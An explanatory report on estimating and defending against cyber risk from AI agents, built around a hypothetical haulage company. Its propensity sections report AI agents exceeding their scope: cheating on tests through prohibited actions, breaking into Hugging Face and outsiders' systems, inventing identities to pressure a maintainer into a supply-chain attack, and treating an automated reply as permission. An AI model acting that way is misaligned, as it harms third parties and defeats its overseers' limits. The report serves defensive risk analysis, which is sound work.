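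The parts of the estimate multiply, unlike those in Anthropic's additive risk score, so leaving one out can make the estimate badly wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had the skill to break into another company, and their test gave them a reason to try, but they would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI if their computers had had no route to the internet. An agent that tries to break in during every third run but always fails will set off alarms and have little other effect. When a person directs the agent, most of the propensity to attack is the person's, and the remaining task is to estimate how often the model refuses.

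### Capability: simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures AI systems' cyber capabilities on simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range named The Last Ones, in which an agent must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The network has four sections and about 20 computers, according to The Decoder, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the steps. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to gain entry first, for example by phishing an employee.

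| Range | Results published | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

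In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for May, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports an earlier success rate of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with one of 26% to 88%, so luck could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. The later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had got stuck, and this is better evidence of improvement.

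The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and did not penalise agents for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, its harder range. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for the office, the administrators and the researchers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on the computers. AISI did not plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that both Astra models succeeded in every run that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

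Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions, acknowledged in AISI's report, that made the agents' attack easier. A faulty router setting let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on security, said the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves.

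The simulated network's lack of defenders matters less for the haulage company than for a bank. A bank has staff watching its network overnight, but the haulage company's office is empty from Friday evening to Monday. The company's own network may well be less secure than the simulated one.

### Five levels of attacker

A completion rate gives little indication of which human attackers an agent resembles. To compare the two, analysts can use the operational capacity (OC) scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) devised it in *Securing AI Model Weights* to describe who might try to steal an AI company's models.

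| Level | Kind of operation | Comparable to | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with general security skills, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic attacks | One such person with some equipment of their own, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million |
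| OC4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, for several years | Up to $1 billion |

The scale works because skill, staff, time and money usually rise together, but with AI agents they do not. GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 is well within the budget for OC1, although few amateurs could break into a hardened network in a weekend. At the other end, OC4 and OC5 include human spies, physical break-ins and access that states have built up over many years, none of which an inference provider sells. If the four extortionists used such an agent, they might have the technical skill of an OC3 group but still lack its servers, its contacts and any insider. Analysts should therefore rate an AI attacker on each component instead of giving it a single level.

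### Propensity: what agents do without being asked

Zero Energy measured what agents could do when told to attack. AISI has also studied how often agents exceed their instructions. In July 2026 it reported that every model it had examined sometimes cheated on its cyber tests by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

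A week later, AISI's own agents attacked outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cyber ranges with open internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none.

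In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims through software they trust. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

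AISI then tested OpenAI's models for the same behaviour in a simulation. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

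These percentages count completed attacks, so they reflect both propensity and capability. A model that tried often but wrote unconvincing messages would score low, so GPT-5.5's score of zero alone doesn't show whether it refrained from attacking or tried and failed. Some of the rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra may come from greater skill.

### Why these are not real-world rates

In OpenAI's own tests, the two newer models ranked the other way round. OpenAI simulated tasks of the kind its staff give to its coding agent and described Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol, or about 6 and 13 flags per 10,000 tasks.

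OpenAI has an interest in the result, but both findings could be true. Most of OpenAI's tasks gave an agent little reason to misbehave, whereas AISI built a situation to test whether Astra would repeat a known kind of failure. The tests also counted different kinds of misconduct. OpenAI's flags included, for example, using a service credential to read internal messages, which is different from attacking a stranger's software.

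Several features of AISI's tests probably raised the rates. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the agents' job was to break into something. OpenAI points out that in the July runs nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. Faulty instructions also led some agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, though others misbehaved when they had everything they needed. Before the later simulation, AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

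The 19 actions also aren't independent observations. Most came from a single sustained effort by one agent, and that agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

Agents that suspect they are in a simulation may behave better because they think they are being watched, or attack more freely because they think the victims aren't real, so a measured attack rate could be too low or too high. Anthropic examined the second possibility after Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a misconfigured test. The model had repeatedly stated that its environment was simulated. When researchers reran it from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Defenders therefore can't assume that a model that attacks in simulations will hold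 back outside them.

To turn a test result into a rate for the haulage company, an analyst would need to know how often the company's agents meet similar conditions. Suppose that one run in 500 involves a difficult task with the permitted route blocked and the internet open, and that the agent attacks someone in 5% of those runs and never otherwise. The overall rate is then 1/500 × 5%, or 1 in 10,000. AISI's work can help estimate the 5%, but only the company can find out whether its agents meet those conditions in one run in 500 or one in 50,000.

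### Access: who can get such an agent, and what it can reach

People who want to direct an attack first need access to a model. AISI tested versions of Astra that had their cyber safeguards disabled and are not available to the public. Open-weight models have no such barrier. AISI found that two recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

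That forecast is uncertain. AISI warned that it could not predict from its comparison whether open models would match the jumps that began with Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than on the shorter tasks. But if the forecast is right, Zhang's point about open weights applies in full, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

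An attacker with a suitable model still has to get into the victim's network and evade its defenders or act before they can respond. The overstepping agent often needs to do none of this, because its operator has paid for the model, connected it to the internet and given it passwords. The operator can therefore reduce the agent's access without waiting for better models or stronger laws.

### Estimating attacks that people order

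Researchers have developed two methods for estimating how AI changes the risk from human attackers. Google DeepMind's method identifies the stages of an attack that AI makes easier or less expensive. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) started with more than 12,000 real cases of people using AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat analysts, and derived seven typical attack chains from them. They identified the bottlenecks in each chain, the stages that take the most time, money or expertise, then assessed how well models performed tasks from those stages.

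Writing the fake invoice was never a bottleneck for the extortion group, so a model that does it in ten seconds saves only an hour. The nine days inside the network take much more work, and an agent that reduced them to an afternoon would let the same four people attack a haulier every day. Defenders who use this method watch for bottleneck stages that start to take less time and effort, and try to make them harder and slower again. DeepMind judged that the models of early 2025 were unlikely by themselves to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That assessment is now out of date, but a team could repeat the analysis with newer models.

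The non-profit SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett, Murray and colleagues, uses nine models to estimate the harm from particular kinds of attack. Each model divides an attack into ATT&CK steps and estimates four quantities, with and without help from AI: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success, and the damage. In a Delphi study, experts gave estimates separately, saw the group's answers and then revised their own. The researchers also used language models as simulated experts. They asked both groups what a given benchmark score implied for an attacker's chances. A computer then drew thousands of values from the ranges of estimates to produce a range of possible losses.

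Suppose 20 groups each attack ten hauliers a year, and every successful attack costs $1 million. An attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 25%, so 5% of attacks succeed.

Without AI: 20 × 10 × 5% × $1 million = $10 million a year

Now an AI agent raises the success rate of the middle step from 40% to 64%, which raises the overall rate to 8%. It also lets each group attack 16 hauliers, and five new groups start attacking.

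With AI: 25 × 16 × 8% × $1 million = $32 million a year

The agent improved one step by little more than half, but losses more than tripled because it also increased the number of attacks. A capability test would measure only the improvement in that step. The number of new groups is a judgement about people that experts can easily get wrong. Still, when two experts disagree, this kind of model shows which figure they disagree about.

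### When nobody ordered the attack

Both methods assume attackers who compare costs with rewards, so they need several changes before they fit an overstepping agent. One is to replace the number of attackers and how often each attacks with the number of runs multiplied by the rate of attempts per run. Attempts then increase with use, even if criminals' plans don't change.

A criminal who can attack at a tenth of the cost will look for more victims. An agent reconciling delivery figures won't look for more victims because attacks are cheaper, but it may try to attack more often if the company gives it harder tasks, or if its developer's training has rewarded forcing its way past obstacles. DeepMind's analysis of bottlenecks would have to start from the obstacles an agent meets in its work instead of the expenses of a criminal business.

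The haulage company's coding agent also has fewer steps to complete. It already has a login and a cloud credential, so the success rate for the steps that would obtain them is 100%. The victim of such an agent is more likely to face deleted data, an outage or legal action by a supplier than the ransom demand expected from an extortionist.

With these changes, the calculation is simple. Suppose the company's agents complete 50,000 runs a year and attempt an attack once in every 10,000 runs. Assume also that 10% of attempts succeed and that each success costs $2 million.

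50,000 × 1/10,000 × 10% × $2 million = $1 million expected loss a year

All four numbers are invented, but the company could get the first from its own records and estimate the last from its contracts and the cost of its systems. The attempt rate is by far the hardest to estimate.

| Attempts | Attempts per year | Successes per year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 runs | 0.5 | 0.05 | $100,000 |
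| 1 in 10,000 runs | 5 | 0.5 | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 50 | 5 | $10 million |

A tenfold error in either direction is quite possible, because GPT-5.6 Sol's rates in the tests above range from about 0.13% to 12.6%, depending on the task and on what counted as misconduct. The company should therefore show its board the whole table, since a single figure of $1 million would look more certain than it is.

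Testing can narrow the range only slowly. If an agent makes no attempt in 30,000 independent runs, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate of attempts is below 1 in 10,000. AISI's 122 runs were too few to measure a rate that low, and weren't meant to.

### Are undirected agents still a small part of the problem?

Some security teams would say that making these estimates isn't worth the trouble. Human attackers carry out extortion, fraud and espionage every day, while confirmed attacks by overstepping agents in 2026 were few, and nearly all came from developers' or evaluators' tests with safeguards switched off. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. After its first disclosures, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity in all.

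There is also a good general argument for relying on data from past attacks. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (Huff, Dale and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that attackers tend to reuse a fairly small set of techniques. Its planning system simulates attackers using sequences of ATT&CK techniques from earlier intrusions, then selects defences that fit a company's budget. Starting from past intrusions seems sensible when the attackers are human.

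The short list of known agent attacks is limited evidence that such attacks are rare. Anthropic's four incidents in 481 million transcripts work out to about 1 in 120 million, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. Anthropic's initial search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cyber test, and found three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000. Neither figure is the attack rate for an AI office assistant. Incidents can also go undiscovered for months. One of Anthropic's took place in January and came to light in August, and OpenAI took about two months to discover what its agent had done to the Medicare portal.

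A bigger problem is that last year's frequencies may not hold, because capability doesn't always rise smoothly. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold in a year, and two later models beat that trend. The estimates for long tasks rest on only six tasks. Results on Zero Energy show how abrupt the change can be. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, but never solved Zero Energy, while the two Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. An estimate based on Sol's record would have put the success rate at zero. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

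Copies of one model also tend to fail together. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which happened to share a name with the fictional target in their exercise. Among four employees, at least one would probably have asked before attacking. The faulty set-up that the runs shared may have contributed as well as the shared model. Copies don't always act alike, since most Mythos 5 runs at AISI attacked nobody, but they are still much less independent than the sum above assumes.

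Suppose, for illustration, that the company's agents never attempt an attack in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a new version of the model attempts an attack in one of every 1,000 runs. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000 runs, and the expected loss is still $1 million a year, but the company loses $10 million in one year and nothing in the other nine.

| | Same rate every year | One bad year in ten |
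|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Loss in a bad year | Usually $2 million or $4 million | About $10 million |
| Chance of three years without a successful attack | 22% | 73% |

When failures are correlated, a company is likely to have a clean record for three years even though its expected loss is no lower than if failures were independent. Checking other companies' records won't help if they use the same model, because they will have had the same clean years and will all have failures in the same bad year.

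People are probably behind nearly all the attacks a haulier will face this year, as the sceptics say, and the company should keep using past frequencies to estimate those attacks. For its own agents, it should use the table of three attempt rates, with a line for the bad year. It should redo the estimate whenever the supplier replaces the model or someone widens the agents' permissions, since either change can make earlier runs a poor guide to later ones.

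## Which defences should come first

The haulage company can now roughly estimate what an extortion group, or one of its own agents, might cost it. It still has to decide what its two technicians should do first. They can spare about 20 hours a week for security, and the company's scanner has found several hundred flaws in the software it runs. Defenders' most developed methods are for ranking such flaws.

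### How defenders rank software flaws

When someone reports a flaw in widely used software, it normally gets a public identifier and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, how hard it is to exploit, what access the attacker needs first, whether a user has to do something such as open a file, and how much damage a successful attack would do. A flaw that lets any stranger take over a server through the internet scores close to 10. The base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or what the affected system is used for.

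The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model trained on records of past attempts updates the estimates daily, using factors such as the flaw's age, the software's maker and whether anyone has published code to exploit the flaw. The estimate covers attempts anywhere in the world, so a company has to adjust it for a server that outsiders can't reach.

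A third source is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, or KEV, which the American government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published since 2021. A flaw is added only after attackers have used it, so the information is reliable but late. The flaw in the haulage company's office software could have had a high CVSS score from the start, a low EPSS estimate until somebody published exploit code, and a place in KEV only after investigators found that attackers had used it on another victim's network.

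In June 2026, CISA changed how American civilian agencies must use this information. The previous rule set a flat deadline for everything in KEV, usually 14 days. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaces it with five possible deadlines, which depend on four yes-or-no questions: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate every step of exploiting it, and whether success gives total rather than partial control. Tenable, which sells tools for managing such flaws, lists the deadlines with examples in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

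| Deadline | A flaw that would get it |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | In KEV, on an exposed system, automatable, total control |
| 3 days | The same, but not yet in KEV |
| 14 days | In KEV, on an internal system, not automatable, partial control |
| 60 days | Not in KEV, on an internal system, automatable, partial control |
| Next scheduled upgrade | "No" to the first three questions, and only partial control |

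In CISA's first trial at a large agency, 1% of the flaws fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for an upgrade. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that an agency can lengthen a deadline by taking the affected system off the internet.

None of the four questions covers how important the system is to its owner. An older CISA guide to a decision tree that influenced the directive aimed to rank flaws by their impact on the particular organisation. A private company that copies the new rule should add that factor back, or it will treat its backup server and a canteen screen alike.

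### How fast attackers and defenders are

Exploited flaws began 31% of the breaches in the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years (Verizon, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). The security company Mandiant found almost the same share, 32%, in the intrusions it investigated in 2025. But exploits had already been the most common way in among Mandiant's cases for five years (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). The two companies see different victims, so Verizon's result may reflect a slower change than its announcement suggests.

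Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw has fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attackers began, on average, a week before the maker released a fix. A few flaws that spies had used for months could lower this mean greatly, and many others are not exploited until after the patch. Still, faster patching doesn't help against attacks that come before the patch. Verizon, whose figures cover flaws that are already public, says AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit them from months to hours.

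Defenders are patching more slowly. SecurityWeek, citing the Verizon study, reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, and that organisations patched only 26% of the flaws in KEV, down from 38%. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame this backlog more than AI for the rise in exploitation, though they expect newer AI models to make matters worse.

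Many criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then pass their access to a second group, which carries out the extortion. Mandiant found that the median time between the first group's entry and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the drop to a change in how the groups do business. The first group now installs its partner's tools during the break-in instead of selling the access on a market afterwards, so the faster hand-off is not necessarily a sign of automation. The median time intruders spent in a network before discovery, however, rose from 11 days to 14, and it was 122 days in espionage cases.

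Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data end in October 2025. Mandiant's end in December, so neither set covers the models that took over AISI's hardened practice network. The figures show that defenders were already too slow for the attackers of 2025, but it is still unknown how much AI agents have widened the gap since then.

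### Do past attacks still show what to fix?

If agents make exploitation cheap, rankings based on past attacks may mislead. The argument goes like this:

1. EPSS and KEV rank flaws largely by what attackers have exploited before.
2. Attackers passed over many flaws because exploiting them took too much skilled work.
3. AI agents can do much of that work cheaply.
4. So attackers will start to exploit flaws that the record makes look safe, and defenders who follow the record will fix them too late.

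The first premise is true of KEV by definition and mostly true of EPSS. It also applies to planning systems such as the one by Huff and colleagues, though its simulated attackers may depart from recorded patterns when doing so gives them an advantage. EPSS can adjust to attackers' new habits as data on fresh attempts comes in, but its users are at risk until it does.

The second premise is hard to test because nobody records the attacks that criminals decided were too much trouble. It is plausible for flaws that take an expert several days to exploit. But attackers also ignore flaws because few worthwhile targets have them, and making exploits easier to write won't change that.

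Support for the third premise is uneven. Ensign InfoSecurity, a Singapore company, tested ten leading models on simulated systems. Chee (2026), in *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight*, reports that all ten gained initial access and that six completed every objective in at least two runs. The models were less reliable at later stages, such as getting past endpoint detection, the software that watches each computer for suspicious activity. On that evidence, automation should raise the danger most for flaws on exposed systems. But in AISI's tests, the two Astra models took over a network whose computers had automated protection, which suggests that the later stages are becoming easier too.

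CISA's question about automation deals with part of the problem, but its answers can become outdated. A flaw may get a "no" because one step in exploiting it takes human judgement, and that answer should change to "yes" once an AI agent can supply the judgement. CISA publishes a separate answer for each flaw, so someone has to notice which ones are outdated and revise them.

Critics can fairly reply that criminals will still choose victims by value. A group with an AI agent still has to negotiate with each victim and launder each payment, so it has little use for access to low-value systems such as a thousand canteen screens. This is a good reason to keep the size of the loss in the ranking, but it applies less to agents that overstep their bounds. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were not after money.

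Patching also takes work, because someone has to test the fix and restart the system, and sometimes the fix breaks something. A company can't fix everything at once, even when exploitation takes little effort, so it has to decide how to change the order of its fixes.

### Two flaws at the haulage company

Suppose the company has two flaws to fix. Flaw A is in the software behind its website, which attackers often target. Flaw B is in the system that assigns drivers to loads, and exploiting it has so far taken rare skill. For each flaw, the technicians multiply the chance of a damaging attack in the coming year by the loss it would cause, then divide this expected loss by the hours the fix takes. All the numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the fix removes all the danger.

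| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if attackers exploit it | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Hours to fix | 10 | 4 |
| Chance, from past attacks | 30% | 2% |
| Value of fixing it, per hour | 30% × $200,000 / 10 = $6,000 | 2% × $1 million / 4 = $5,000 |
| Chance, with cheap automated exploitation | 36% | 10% |
| Value of fixing it, per hour | 36% × $200,000 / 10 = $7,200 | 10% × $1 million / 4 = $25,000 |

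Based on past attacks, fixing weakness A comes before fixing weakness B. Automation reverses that order because it makes attackers five times as likely to exploit B, but raises the chance that they exploit A by only a fifth, since they already had the skill to do so.

If automation had raised both chances by a fifth, B's would be 2.4% and its value $6,000 an hour, so A would still come first. To justify changing their order of work, defenders therefore need a reason to think AI helps attackers more with some flaws than with others, not just evidence that it makes attacks more common. The obvious candidate is how difficult each flaw is to exploit.

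The 10% estimate doesn't need to be accurate, however. With A at 36%, B comes first whenever its chance is above 2.9%, so a technician who is unsure whether the true figure is 3% or 15% can still be fairly comfortable starting with B.

The cost of a bad patch could change the result. If the fix for B has a 1 in 20 chance of stopping deliveries for a day, which would cost $400,000, its expected cost is $20,000. At the old 2% chance of attack, that cancels the whole benefit of the fix. At 10%, the fix still saves $80,000, or $20,000 an hour.

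The technicians could fix both flaws in one week, since the fixes take 14 hours in total. With several hundred flaws on the list, the order determines which ones never get fixed. Ranking by value per hour is a shortcut for that larger problem. The system by Huff and colleagues tackles the problem directly, and people check the result before anyone acts on it.

### Eight defences against different attackers

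The two technicians could also spend their 20 hours on defences other than patching. The value of each defence depends partly on whether the agent comes from outside or is one the company already uses. The ratings in this table are judgements about the haulage company, because most of these defences have no published figures for their effect on AI agents.

| Defence | Directed or escaped agent | Another company's overstepping agent | Own agent, hijacked | Own agent, overstepping |
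|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Strong, if the attack needs a known flaw | Strong, on the same condition | Weak | Weak |
| Strong authentication and short-lived credentials | Strong | Strong | Some: shortens the time for misuse | Some: shortens the time for misuse |
| Network segmentation | Strong after entry | Strong after entry | Strong, if the agent has its own segment | Strong, if the agent has its own segment |
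| Limits on outbound traffic | Some: hampers theft and remote control | Some: hampers theft | Strong against theft | Strong: protects other companies too |
| Automated response | Depends on the alarm | Depends on the alarm | Depends on the alarm | Depends on the alarm |
| Decoys | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Tested backups | Strong against destruction, useless against theft | The same | The same | The same |
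| Narrow permissions for own agents | Some: a stolen agent credential opens less | Some, for the same reason | Strong | Strong |

Authentication has the best figures. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that a second login factor cut the risk of account takeover by about 99%. Their study covered ordinary attacks on business accounts, and attackers have since found ways around the second factor. In Mandiant's cases, some criminals phoned a help desk and persuaded staff to reset it, while others stole the long-lived tokens that keep a user logged in. Voice phishing began 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and email phishing began 6%.

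Short-lived credentials should be among the first defences, alongside a second factor, because a token that expires after an hour is much less likely to work when an agent finds it in public code weeks later. Weaknesses of this kind also tend to last. *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*, by the blogger jcmunera, cites Verizon's finding that half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions took almost eight months to fix.

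Segmentation divides a network so that a login stolen in the accounts department can't be used to reach the backup server. The evidence that it works against AI agents is indirect. Guru and colleagues found a link between lateral movement and high risk scores, and a faulty router setting helped the agents in AISI's hardened network. Neither finding measures how many attacks a well-divided network would stop.

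A limit on outbound traffic lets a server or agent contact only approved addresses. With one in place, the haulage company's agent could not send the customer database to a stranger or log in to a supplier's website on its own initiative. The company still has to test that the limit works. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, but they reached the internet anyway.

Backups work against any attacker if they survive the attack, but extortion groups now look for them first. Mandiant saw intruders map where a company stored its backups, delete the copies from cloud storage and disconnect the backup system from the servers it protected. It advises companies to manage backups through a separate system of accounts from the rest of the network, and to store them where nobody can alter them. Testing a backup means restoring a server from it to find out whether this works and how long it takes.

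Researchers have tested decoys against AI agents, and the results depend on the type of decoy and the age of the model. In 2024, the inventors of Mantis, which places instructions for the attacker's language model inside fake services, reported success in over 95% of their trials. By 2026, the agents that Pasquini and his co-authors tested saw through such messages, but fake servers run by a language model did better in the Honeyval tests. All these trials measured whether the decoy fooled the agent, not how much decoys reduce a victim's losses.

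The simplest decoy, a fake administrator password left where an intruder would look, may suit a small company best. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so an alarm about it deserves attention at any hour. It can also reveal that the company's own AI agent is trying passwords it was never given, before the agent tries a real one.

### Will the basics do, or must machines respond?

On one view, AI changes little about what defenders should do. Daniel Lawson of Verizon says "foundational principles of security" and good risk management remain the most effective defence. Kutscher writes that most successful intrusions still result from basic failures by people and organisations. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre agrees in *Frontier AI* (2026), its guidance on the flaws that new models discover. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this view, because the intruders got in with exposed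 credentials.

The opposing school says that defences designed around human attackers can't keep up. Santanu Dutt of the security company Zscaler, whom Chee quotes, compares the change to somebody trying every door and window of a house within minutes, when the owner used to check the locks once a year. Zscaler sells AI-based defences, and so do several of the other experts who recommend them in the article. But they are right about time, because an agent that finishes in an afternoon will be gone before the haulage company's technicians return on Monday, however good their instructions are for the next step.

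The guidance accompanying CISA's directive indicates how long a careful response takes. When a dangerous flaw joins KEV, agencies have two hours to work out whether they may be affected. They then have up to 24 hours to save evidence, patch and begin to contain any intruder, and up to 72 hours to report what happened. That is quick for a government agency, but the agents at Hugging Face went from their first working credentials to several internal clusters in about two days.

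Much of the disagreement disappears once companies automate the basics. Automatic updates and expiring credentials work at night and don't depend on anyone recognising an attack. Automated response does depend on recognising one, because a program has to determine from an alarm that something is wrong before it acts.

Most warnings of rare kinds of attack will be false, so the cost of acting on a false one matters a great deal. Suppose 5% of an alarm's warnings are right, and acting at once on a real attack saves $200,000. Acting then saves an average of 5% × $200,000 = $10,000 per warning. If the action disconnects one clerk's computer for an hour, at a cost of $100, the program should do it every time. If the action shuts down the system that assigns drivers, at a cost of $300,000, false alarms cost an average of 95% × $300,000 = $285,000 per warning, so a person should make that decision,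 whatever the hour.

Automated response carries other risks. An attacker who works out what triggers a shutdown can cause one without completing an attack. The response program needs the power to disable accounts and disconnect servers, which makes its credentials worth stealing. If it uses a language model to read logs, an intruder can plant instructions for the model in them. The program can also destroy evidence, because restarting a computer erases the data in its memory. For this reason, CISA's guidance tells agencies to collect that data before they patch.

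So the haulage company should let programs take steps that it can easily undo, such as ending a login session, disconnecting a laptop or pausing its own coding agent. Pausing the agent overnight disrupts almost nothing, since no customer is waiting for it. Ensign's finding that endpoint detection software hindered several of the models is another reason to run it on every computer. The case for giving programs more power would be stronger if their makers published how often the programs act wrongly in ordinary companies.

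### Who has to do what

The haulage company can't do everything on the list, because some of the controls belong to others. As a victim, it can fix its own vulnerabilities, cancel stolen credentials, restore its systems and report the attack to whoever seems to be running the agent, but it can't stop the model.

The agent's operator can stop it and decides beforehand what it can reach. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET says that an agent with internet access needs limits on which systems it may enter, what it may do when a system blocks it, and when it must ask a person. He wants operators to enforce these limits technically, because an agent can interpret an instruction in its own way. The Hugging Face transcripts support his view, since many agents noted that the company was out of bounds and attacked it anyway.

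Developers control how a model is trained and tested, and they can block requests. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic now blocks requests for things such as ransomware on its most capable models, and asks security professionals to verify themselves before it permits work that could serve attack or defence. These measures don't protect against models whose weights are already public. Developers that test dangerous abilities must also monitor the tests. In Chee's article, Qasim Mithani of the security firm depthfirst says that OpenAI's monitoring was not active during the July incident, and that it could have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been.

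The cloud provider rents out the computers an agent acts from. It can trace an address to a customer, pass on a victim's report and suspend an account. It also chooses customers' default settings, so it can issue credentials that expire and keep new servers off the public internet unless someone decides otherwise. It can't tell whether a customer's agent is doing what the customer asked, and it shouldn't have to guess.

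A company can have several of these roles at once. OpenAI was both developer and operator in July, and the haulage company would be both victim and operator if its own coding agent deleted its customer database. Verizon reports third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, up 60% on the year before, so the haulage company should also write duties for its suppliers into their contracts. One duty would be to report any unauthorised act by a supplier's agents within a day of learning of it, whereas Australia waited weeks for such a report from OpenAI.

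### What the authorities advise

CISA's directive is binding on federal civilian agencies, and CISA encourages others to follow it. The directive mentions AI as a reason for urgency, because attackers who use AI may exploit a vulnerability sooner after its patch is released, leaving defenders less time to install the patch. It describes AI as a tool that people use.

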